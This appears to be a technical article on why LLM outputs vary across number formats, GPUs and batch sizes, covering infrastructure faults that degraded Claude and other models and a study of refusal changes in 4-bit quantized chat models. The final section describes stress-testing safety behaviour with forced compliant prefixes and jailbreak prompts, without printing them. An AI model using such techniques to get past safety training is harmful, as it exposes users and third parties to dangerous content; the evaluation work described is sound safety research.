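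| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, twelve configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 accuracy, standard deviation in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24 answer length, standard deviation in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500 problems on which the texts diverged | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first differing token on MATH500 | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

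The divergence rates come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives "over 90%" for BF16, which fits, but 2.2% for FP32, which doesn't.

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the abstract is a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so the largest difference between two configurations is bigger. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, which makes 9.15 points a little under three problems. On the six A100 configurations, for which the appendix gives every score, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and exactly 13 each time in FP32. The L40S results varied more. With four L40S cards, the scores at the three batch sizes had a standard deviation of 13.47 points. On a 30-problem test, that means the best and worst scores were seven or eight problems apart, so a researcher could have reported an improvement of 23 points by changing only the batch size.

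AIME'24 is a noisy test because it has only 30 problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, from luck alone. The BF16 spread across configurations is about the same size, as if the model had retaken the test independently on each one. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

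The length figure is an average over problems, so for a typical AIME problem the twelve answers differed by thousands of tokens. Some runs presumably repeated themselves until they reached the limit, while others finished early. This is a problem for research on making reasoning models more concise, which has to report lengths. If the problems vary independently, averaging over all 30 would reduce the standard deviation, but only to about 1,700 tokens. The two non-reasoning models also diverged on most MATH500 problems in BF16 (90% and 78%), but their answer lengths varied by only about 50 and 120 tokens, and their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

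Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy showed no clear pattern, so they measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the outputs diverged. In BF16, the standard deviation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. In FP16 it was roughly a seventh of that, close to the eightfold reduction expected from three extra fraction bits. The hardware settings mattered much less than the number format. On MATH500, the standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 0.39 points on A100s and 0.36 on L40S cards. Probabilities varied slightly more with smaller batches. They usually varied more with four GPUs than with two on the L40S, but often less on the A100.

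### How one token changes an answer

Such texts typically diverge at a near tie like the one between "know" and "have". The third candidate, "need", had a probability of about 3% in both runs. If the gap between the two highest logits is $g$, the second token ranks above the first only when rounding shifts the logits relative to each other by more than $g$. Yuan and colleagues found that this gap is often very small in reasoning models.

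Even a rare flip becomes likely over a long answer. Suppose each token has the same small chance $q$ of flipping between two copies. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens comes out identical is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, about 90% of 1,000-token answers stay identical. The share falls to half at 6,900 tokens and to 5% at 30,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models reach. Someone who tests two copies on questions with short answers could conclude that they match, then find that nearly every long answer differs.

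The BF16 results are far worse than this example. If twelve runs first disagree at token 65 on average, the chance that at least one of them diverges is roughly 1 in 65 at each token. At that rate, the chance that all twelve runs give the same 1,000-token answer is about two in ten million.

Treating $q$ as constant is crude, because a model copying an equation from the previous line has hardly any plausible alternatives for the next token, whereas the start of a sentence often has several. Flips also differ in their effects. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "that" in place of "the", which may leave the solution unchanged. A flip between two ways of attacking a problem can lead one run into an approach that fails.

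A lot of software relies on greedy decoding to give the same output each time for the same input. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists as examples test suites that check for changes in a model's output, systems in which one model grades another, and training one model on another's answers.

### LayerCast and the price of FP32

Computing in FP32 removes most of the divergence, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights of the linear layers (the ones that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16 and does all the arithmetic in FP32. The program expands each layer's weights to FP32 when the model reaches that layer, so only one matrix at a time takes up the extra space. The expansion is exact because it only adds zeros to the end of each number's fraction bits. The inputs and results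 of each multiplication stay in FP32, which avoids the coarse rounding that magnifies small differences.

LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved the same number of AIME problems in all six configurations, which used two or four A100s, and scored either 86.6% or 86.8% on MATH500. Its outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

Those tests used only one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tried LayerCast's arithmetic on the A100, the L40S and the H100. It ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs, and none gave the same bits on all three chips. Where two chips gave different results, between 88 and 99% of the output numbers differed, though by at most five millionths of the output's scale. The differences remain because NVIDIA's library still picks a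 different kernel for each chip, and LayerCast only makes them smaller. Differences that small seldom change a token, but they could.

LayerCast also saves memory without saving much time, because a chip generating text spends most of its time reading weights, and under LayerCast it reads the expanded FP32 copy. The same paper presents a successor that runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast by expanding the weights inside the multiplication kernel, so that the chip reads them in BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a partial remedy with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to latency in batches of up to four. It reduces disagreement between number formats but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

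### Which conditions change the bits

Two copies can produce the same text even when their internal numbers differ, so Cankaya compared the internal numbers and the token probabilities directly. He gave both copies the same tokens to process, whatever each would have chosen, so that one different token choice wouldn't affect the rest of the comparison.

In one test, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model processed a prompt of 1,134 tokens ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products. The ten runs on a given product always agreed in every bit. Two versions of the A100, with different connectors and in different data centres, also agreed exactly, which rules out an effect from manufacturing differences between individual cards. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also agreed with one another. Every other pair of products differed. The A40 belongs to the same generation as the A100, yet their results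 differed almost as much as those of the A100 and H100. This complicates Cankaya's explanation, which attributes all the differences to boundaries between chip architectures. An operator who replaces a card with another of the same generation can't assume that the results will stay identical in every bit.

Software can matter as much as the chip. Cankaya attributes the 1 to 5% change between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 to changes in the set of kernels in NVIDIA's matrix library. Minor firmware differences had no effect.

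The way an operator divides a model among GPUs can affect its results. Cankaya put successive layers of a Mistral model on one, two and four A100s, and the results stayed identical because each sum still took place on a single chip. Yuan and colleagues split each layer across several GPUs, which divides the sums themselves among chips and can change the results.

Batch size has an irregular effect. Some neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results because the software added numbers in the same order for both. When the model was reading a prompt rather than generating text, batch size had no effect beyond about 4,000 tokens. In a small experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the same greedy answer to one prompt when the prompt ran alone, with 31 or 127 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed prompts. In a batch of eight, the answer changed at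 token 58, which a test of only the larger batches would have missed.

Cankaya could turn run-to-run variation on and off in a 4-bit integer copy of Qwen3-8B, made with a method called GPTQ, by changing the kernel. The copy's outputs varied with a kernel that uses atomic additions and were identical on every run with another. A copy made with a different method, AWQ, also gave identical outputs. Among the larger models he tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave outputs that varied from run to run, and he traced that to its 4-bit integer format as well.

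Cankaya ranks the causes roughly by size. Number format and quantization come first, then the implementation of attention, then the type of GPU. Batch size, the splitting of layers across GPUs, and the difference between reading a prompt and generating text come last. Part of the evidence comes from reruns in which he changed both the type of GPU and one other condition. He divided the resulting distance by the distance from changing the GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means the effect of the other change is too small to detect on top of the hardware difference.

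| Extra change | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization method, AWQ or GPTQ | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Implementation of attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size, nine sizes from 1 to 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel with or without atomic additions | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Layers split across 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | 0.90 | not measured |

The top row reflects more than differences in arithmetic, because AWQ and GPTQ round the weights differently and so produce different sets of weights. The ranking also can't be used to predict which change will alter the most text. Batch size is near the bottom, but changing it was enough to produce Thinking Machines' eighty answers.

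Outputs can also differ between machines because the prompts differ. The prompt template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that when tests continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to diverge between GPUs that otherwise agreed completely. The Llama 3.1 prompt in Yuan and colleagues' appendix has a fixed date, 26 July 2024, so their results should be free of this error.

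### Whether the models behaved differently

Two copies can produce different text and still behave the same, since at ordinary temperatures the sampler would draw a new answer each time anyway. On this view, a copy's behaviour is its whole distribution of answers, and it is enough for two copies to have equivalent distributions.

In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues ran the models on AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7, either 16 or 64 times in each configuration, and averaged the scores. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the six A100 configurations look very different from those from greedy decoding.

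| Decoding | Format | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one run | BF16 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Greedy, one run | FP32 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Random, average of 16 runs | BF16 | 53.1% | 56.9% |
| Random, average of 16 runs | FP32 | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Random, average of 64 runs | BF16 | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| Random, average of 64 runs | FP32 | 53.4% | 55.6% |

Averaged over 64 runs, the six BF16 scores are within one point of each other. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, chance alone would give these averages a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, and the observed standard deviation is 0.37. The results therefore show no sign that the configuration changed how often the model was right. A change of half a point would have been too small to detect, but a change of five points is very unlikely.

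Yuan and colleagues conclude instead that low precision adds variance of its own, because FP32 had the smallest spread in most of their comparisons. They say researchers who use BF16 may therefore need more runs for the same confidence. That doesn't seem to follow. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exactly the same FP32 average on AIME'24 in all six configurations, so the configurations almost certainly shared their random seeds. A second FP32 configuration therefore largely repeats the random choices of the first and gets a similar score. In BF16 the outputs diverge early, so each configuration amounts to a fresh set of samples. The number of runs needed to estimate a model's true average depends on the random variation between samples, which should be about the same in either format.

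The FP32 greedy score was reproducible but unrepresentative. It was 43.3% every time, 11 points below the model's average with random sampling. The six BF16 greedy scores average 45.6%, so most of that gap probably comes from greedy decoding itself rather than from one unlucky path.

*Stochastic CHAOS* takes the objection much further, claiming that "deterministic inference kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty and explore several lines of reasoning. It mainly argues that a model defines a distribution over answers, and that giving a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. One experiment measured how much of their accuracy 17 models kept when the questions in four older tests of language understanding were reworded. For nearly every model and test, a majority vote of ten random samples preserved more accuracy than one greedy answer. Claude, for example, kept 85 to 91% of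 its accuracy with the vote and 79 to 82% with the greedy answer.

This is a fair argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, though the vote also uses ten times as much computation. It does not count against reproducible arithmetic, because the experiment compares two ways of choosing tokens without changing the hardware, and a server with batch-invariant kernels can still draw random samples from a recorded seed. The paper accepts bitwise reproducibility for debugging, regression tests and exact on-policy training. For evaluation, its advice is similar to that of Yuan and colleagues, who also favour averaging many random samples.

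Random sampling does not shield individual answers from rounding. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities changed when a prompt shared its batch with different questions. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910. The fluctuations were of similar size on all of them. They were significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. The softmax formula accounts for the small effect at the ends, since a small change $\delta$ in one logit changes that token's probability $p$ by about

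$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

A token probability of 0.5 moves 25 times as far as one of 0.01. Fu and colleagues infer that the effect on sampled text is probably not negligible. They must be right about single answers, because a random draw near the boundary between two tokens can fall on the other side. But the averages of 64 runs suggest that such changes don't add up to a different rate of correct answers.

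The averages can still hide changes in individual answers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied this mainly in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They found that individual predictions varied with settings such as batch size, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In some cases the model switched from one wrong answer to another, which even a question-by-question accuracy score would not show. When asked what is most likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights, chose "cold temperatures" in BF16 and FP16 and "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit integer format. The right answer was heavier rainfall.

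The paper's headline statistic, a "sample-level" standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, mostly measures the difference between questions a model gets right and questions it gets wrong, so it is weak evidence of the widespread instability the paper reports. In a check on ordinary left-to-right models, Llama-2-7B scored 78.24% on a test of physical common sense at every temperature setting, yet its sample-level standard deviation was still 0.4127. That is almost exactly √(0.7824 × 0.2176), the value for any model with that accuracy, however stable. The changed predictions are better evidence of instability, as are the scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where moving Qwen2.5-7B between A100s and H100s changed the result by 3.7 points, or six problems.

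The evidence for larger models is narrower because Yuan and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion weights. Xin and colleagues varied the server load on models of 30 and 70 billion weights, which changed many of the texts but barely changed the 30-billion-weight model's accuracy. They used short school problems and a single type of GPU, so their results are weak evidence about answers of 30,000 tokens on mixed hardware.

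Nearly all these studies also score answers as right or wrong in mathematics, programming or multiple-choice tests. They did not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests equally often on every configuration. The reassuring averages come from configurations that, as far as anyone knows, all did the arithmetic correctly. Ordinary rounding errors did not consistently raise or lower the sampled scores, but a fault in the code for one type of chip can push many answers in the same direction.

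## Claude on three kinds of chip in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models' answers worse. Anthropic's unusually detailed report of 17 September, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), attributes the decline entirely to infrastructure, not to any change in the models.

Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service or through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for the different implementations. It aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever platform handles the request. This is behavioural equivalence, since the text of the answers can differ.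 The postmortem doesn't specify how much quality may vary or how engineers measure it, so an outsider can't tell how strict the standard is.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Models | Dates in 2025 | Largest share of requests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Anthropic's service, Bedrock, Vertex AI | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix 4 September | 16% in the worst hour |
| TPU misconfiguration | Anthropic's service | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Not given |
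| Compiler fault | Anthropic's service, on TPUs | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back from 4 September | Not given |

The postmortem gives both starting dates for the compiler fault. The company's status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), has 26 August.

### Short requests on long-context servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's service began sending some Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, and this unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

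About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This could happen even if few requests were misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. But the chances were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

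The rate also depended on where people bought access. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The status page listed the fault as resolved on 9 September, but according to the postmortem, the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September.

As far as the postmortem shows, this fault had nothing to do with numerical errors. The servers may have done their arithmetic correctly, but in a configuration meant for other requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why that configuration gave worse answers to short prompts.

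### Thai words in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. A user who asked a question in English could find the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the answer, Chinese characters, or an obvious syntax error in code. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

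Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to have caused the errors in the model's numbers here. Under the softmax formula, a token's logit must rise by about 13.8 for its probability to go from one in a million to one half. For logits between 16 and 32, that is about 110 BF16 steps, whereas a single step was enough to explain the switch from "know" to "have" in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Anthropic says little more about the mechanism, so it isn't clear which part of the calculation failed.

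### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler fault began with number formats. It affected Claude's sampler, which uses a method called top-p. The sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then draws at random from those. This prevents it from choosing any of the thousands of very unlikely tokens. The method requires sorting the tokens by probability, and because a Claude model is spread over tens of chips or more, the chips have to exchange data to do this.

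In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU program occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the sampler should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround and later found the cause. The program calculated probabilities in BF16, but the part of a TPU that processes vectors works natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, can therefore speed it up by running some operations in FP32, which the compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits by default.

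The extra precision could cause errors because the compiler added it to some operations and not to others. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400, an operation in FP32 ranks the first one higher. In BF16, both numbers round to 0.4004, so an operation that uses the rounded values treats the tokens as tied and may pick the second. The two operations can then rank different tokens first. Anthropic reports that such mismatches sometimes removed the top token from consideration, though it doesn't describe the step that discarded it.

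A code change of 11 August 2025 included a short program that reproduced the mismatch and showed that the compiler was behaving as designed. Two weeks later Anthropic deployed a rewritten sampler that fixed the mismatch. The rewrite also removed the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary.

The workaround had also been hiding a more serious fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by accepting some mistakes among the less probable ones. One way to do this is to divide the tokens into bins, keep only the most probable token in each bin, and sort those tokens. If the second and third most probable tokens share a bin, the third is lost, which hardly matters when there are many bins. The most probable token should always be kept, because it ranks first in its bin. But on TPUs, for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation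 sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

The fault was very hard to find because it came and went. It depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k step, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The postmortem doesn't explain this, but optimising compilers commonly behave this way. They merge neighbouring operations, rearrange data in memory and choose instructions to suit the size of the input. Changing an apparently unrelated line, or inspecting an intermediate value, can therefore make the compiler produce different machine code for the top-k step, and that code may not contain the error. The batch size also varied with the load on the server, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

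Anthropic rolled back the new sampler for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the fault. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too, as a precaution. They had meanwhile found that exact top-k no longer slowed the servers as much as it once had, so they switched to it and moved some more operations to FP32. This repair slightly changed the model's output, since exact top-k can include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic advises that a few users may want to adjust their top-p setting.

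### Rounding noise and implementation error

In the earlier experiments, correct copies differed because each machine carried out the intended calculation but rounded it differently. This rounding noise has no intended direction, so a given difference may help one answer and harm another. That fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that averages over 64 samples stayed steady.

An implementation error differs from rounding because the program computes something other than what its developers intended. The error can be much larger than a few units in the last place, and it can push every affected answer the same way. For a token with a probability of 0.97, rounding that moves the logit by a BF16 step of 0.125 changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. If the sampler drops the token, its probability falls to zero and every other token becomes about 33 times as likely. The compiler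 fault could remove the model's best choice but could not make it more likely, so averaging over more answers would not cancel out the effect.

The bug of December 2024 shows how an ordinary numerical difference can become an error. The difference between FP32 and BF16 was of the usual size, and both rankings were defensible on their own, but the program relied on two operations agreeing exactly about which token ranked highest. Anyone who moves a model to a new chip therefore has to measure how far the numbers drift and also look for places where the code compares two results.

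A large but rare error may barely change a model's average score, and churn and shift could then both look like ordinary noise.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before a change reaches all users. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group first. None of these steps revealed the problems users were complaining about.

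Such faults are hard to detect partly because benchmark scores vary by chance. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of a 500-question benchmark right, and a fault makes 0.8% of its answers wrong regardless of the question. The expected score falls by 0.64 percentage points, while the standard error of the score is about 1.8 points. Even if the model's normal score were known exactly, it would take more than 15,000 questions for the drop to equal two standard errors. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, it would lower the score by nearly 13 points, and 500 questions would be plenty to detect it, but only if they were routed the same way as users' requests. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would miss the fault, however many users' requests it affected.

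Anthropic also points out that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token in a program may correct it and pass the benchmark's tests, but a customer would still see a stray Thai word in an English answer. User reports were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret. Each fault had its own symptoms, and the rates differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback.

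Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. One of the simplest changes is a check for unexpected characters before a new version is released. This check can be far more sensitive than a benchmark because a working model almost never produces such characters. If a fault puts Thai characters into one in a thousand English answers, a test of 10,000 answers will find about ten cases, compared with almost none from a working server.

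Detecting the compiler fault requires a different kind of test. An engineer can give the same scores to the TPU's top-k operation and to an ordinary processor, then check that both return the same top token. This test needs no benchmark questions, but it has to use the batch sizes and surrounding operations that occur in production. Otherwise the compiler may produce code without the fault, and the test will miss it.

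All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The faults it describes are consistent with that claim, but the postmortem contains no data that an outsider could use to check it.

### Other cases in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI found a milder hardware problem a few weeks later, after complaints about its programming tool Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team ran evaluations on every type of hardware it used and found slight performance problems on some older machines. A statistical model of user retention gave the finding some support, and OpenAI took the machines out of service. The report doesn't say whether the arithmetic was at fault. The team also traced answers that changed language mid-sentence to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its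 output has a required form. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in long programming tasks. According to a news summary of the company's technical post, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers could reproduce the problem only by simulating heavy production traffic, and then in three to five of every 10,000 requests. Zhipu uses separate machines to read prompts and to generate text. Under load, the system could reuse a slot in the KV cache, the store of vectors for earlier tokens, before all the writes from its previous use had finished. In a second fault, a calculation could start before its cached data had finished loading. Either fault could make the model read the wrong vectors and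 write nonsense, without any problem in its weights, rounding or compiler.

Zhipu found a warning sign in speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted unusually few drafted tokens in garbled answers and unusually many in repetitive ones. Zhipu now stops an answer automatically when the acceptance rate goes outside set limits, so it can catch the fault in live traffic without a test question or a known right answer.

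Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, this time without any fault in the servers that run the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
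- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

The evaluations again missed the problems at first. Two unrelated changes hid the deletion bug from engineers, as the December workaround had hidden the top-k fault. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* notes that this was the second time in seven months that Anthropic had learned of a real decline from its users.

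Many of those users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the explanation did little to end the speculation, partly because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. Complaints alone can't settle such a dispute, and they are not always right. In October 2026, a post asking whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber" drew more than 900,000 views. An outside tracker that tests the model on the same 78 questions every day had found no change up to the day before the post.

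## Three chat models and their 4-bit copies

Unlike the faults at Anthropic, quantization changes a model's weights. The chat models that people run on phones and laptops are usually quantized copies. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space and is nearly as capable. Often a third party makes it with a single command and checks little besides its capability. The developer may have carefully tested which requests the original refuses, but those results apply to the copy only if rounding the weights didn't change what the model refuses.

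### Sixteen values for each weight

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups, commonly of 64. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits can label sixteen levels, and sixteen evenly spaced levels over that range lie 0.1 apart. The program stores a scale $s$ (the spacing) and an offset $z$ (the lowest level) for the group, and turns each weight $w$ into a whole number $q$ from 0 to 15:

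$$q = \text{round}\left(\frac{w - z}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q + z.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $z = -0.8$, a weight of 0.23 becomes 10.3, which rounds to 10. When the model runs, the program converts the 10 back into 0.2, so the rounding error is −0.03. No weight in this group changes by more than 0.05.

The 64 weights in a group take 256 bits. The scale and the offset add 16 bits each, for a total of 288 bits, or 4.5 per weight. Groups of 32 take 5 bits per weight, but a smaller group usually spans a narrower range, so its levels are closer together. An 8-bit copy has 256 levels per group, so their spacing is 17 times finer.

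Four-bit rounding changes weights much more than the rounding in earlier sections. Storing a weight in BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%. In two of the models below, the 4-bit rounding error of a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the matrix's magnitude.

A single unusually large weight stretches its group's range and leaves coarser levels for the other 63, so several methods try to improve on plain rounding. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the inputs that matter most, then scales up the weights that multiply those inputs so that these weights lose less precision. GPTQ also uses sample text. After rounding each column of a matrix, it adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Q4_K_M, a format used by the program llama.cpp, stores compact scales for small blocks of weights and keeps some matrices at 6 bits.

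### Testing a copy against its original

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their BF16 originals. The experiments took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. Kaya set the main tests before seeing the relevant data, but the plan is recorded as dated entries in a private code repository, so outsiders have to request its history.

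Kaya tested the models on harmful requests in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya gave the model the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 requests and let it continue. The tokens came from a version of the same model that had lost its tendency to refuse. This setting tests how easily the model stops refusing, but it isn't a realistic attack, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the free start, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests phrased to get around a model's safety training. All replies used greedy decoding and stopped after at most 128 tokens.

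A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply did what the request asked, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the reply was unsafe. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, in random order and without knowing which copy had written which reply.

Every comparison is paired, meaning that both copies answer the same prompts. If $b$ of $n$ prompts change from refusal to compliance and $c$ change the other way, then

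$$\text{churn} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{shift} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

Prompts with the same label on both copies don't affect the shift. If quantization had no net effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to move in either direction, and an exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The shift would then have a standard error of about $\sqrt{\text{churn}/n}$. With 18% churn, an audit of 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.2 points, so it can easily show a shift of several points when there is none. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 1,800 prompts.

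### Most of the text changes and the rate stays put

Kaya first measured 8-bit copies, which ought to behave almost exactly like the originals. Most of an 8-bit copy's replies in the forced start differed from its original's, even though the two assign nearly the same probability to ordinary text.

| Forced start | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit: replies identical in every token | 8% | 35% | 7% |
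| 8-bit: churn in the judge's labels | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit: shift towards harmful replies, in points | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit: churn in the judge's labels | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit: shift towards harmful replies, in points | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

When Kaya generated 100 replies a second time from the same BF16 weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, every token was the same, so the computer itself did not cause these differences. As with a change of hardware, a small disturbance was enough to change which token the model chose when two were nearly tied. A forced start puts many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a changed reply can easily get a different label. But the changes go in both directions, and all three 8-bit shifts are within two standard errors of zero.

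Someone who sees a 4-bit copy answer a request that the original refused therefore learns very little about the copy. With random sampling, two runs of the original Llama got different labels on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy got different labels on 19.4%. By this measure, the copy was hardly distinguishable from a second run of the original. Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit copy was an exception, because its labels also varied more from one of its own runs to the next.

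Researchers first described this pattern in test scores. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tried six quantization schemes on seven tests and found that accuracy changed by at most 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. It seems odd that the two kinds of flip balance, since only one of the three other options in a four-option question would make a wrong answer right.

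A 4-bit copy can change some of the original model's answers and still get nearly the same score, because rounding changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that the gap in probability between a model's two leading options was much smaller when its answer was wrong, which makes wrong answers easier to overturn. In a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the copy loses three right answers and changes about five wrong ones. If half of those five become correct, the score hardly changes.

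### Two shifts in opposite directions

One model, Qwen2.5-3B, did shift at 4 bits in the forced start. By the judge's labels, the original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts and the 4-bit copy on 24.2%. The label changed on 101 prompts, 68 of them towards harm. The shift was 11.0 percentage points by Llama Guard's labels and 19.4 by the human labels.

Over both copies, the judge found harm in 21.1% of Qwen's replies and Kaya found it in 38.3%. The human figure is so much higher partly because replies stopped at 128 tokens. Many of Qwen's replies opened with something like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content was in the text.

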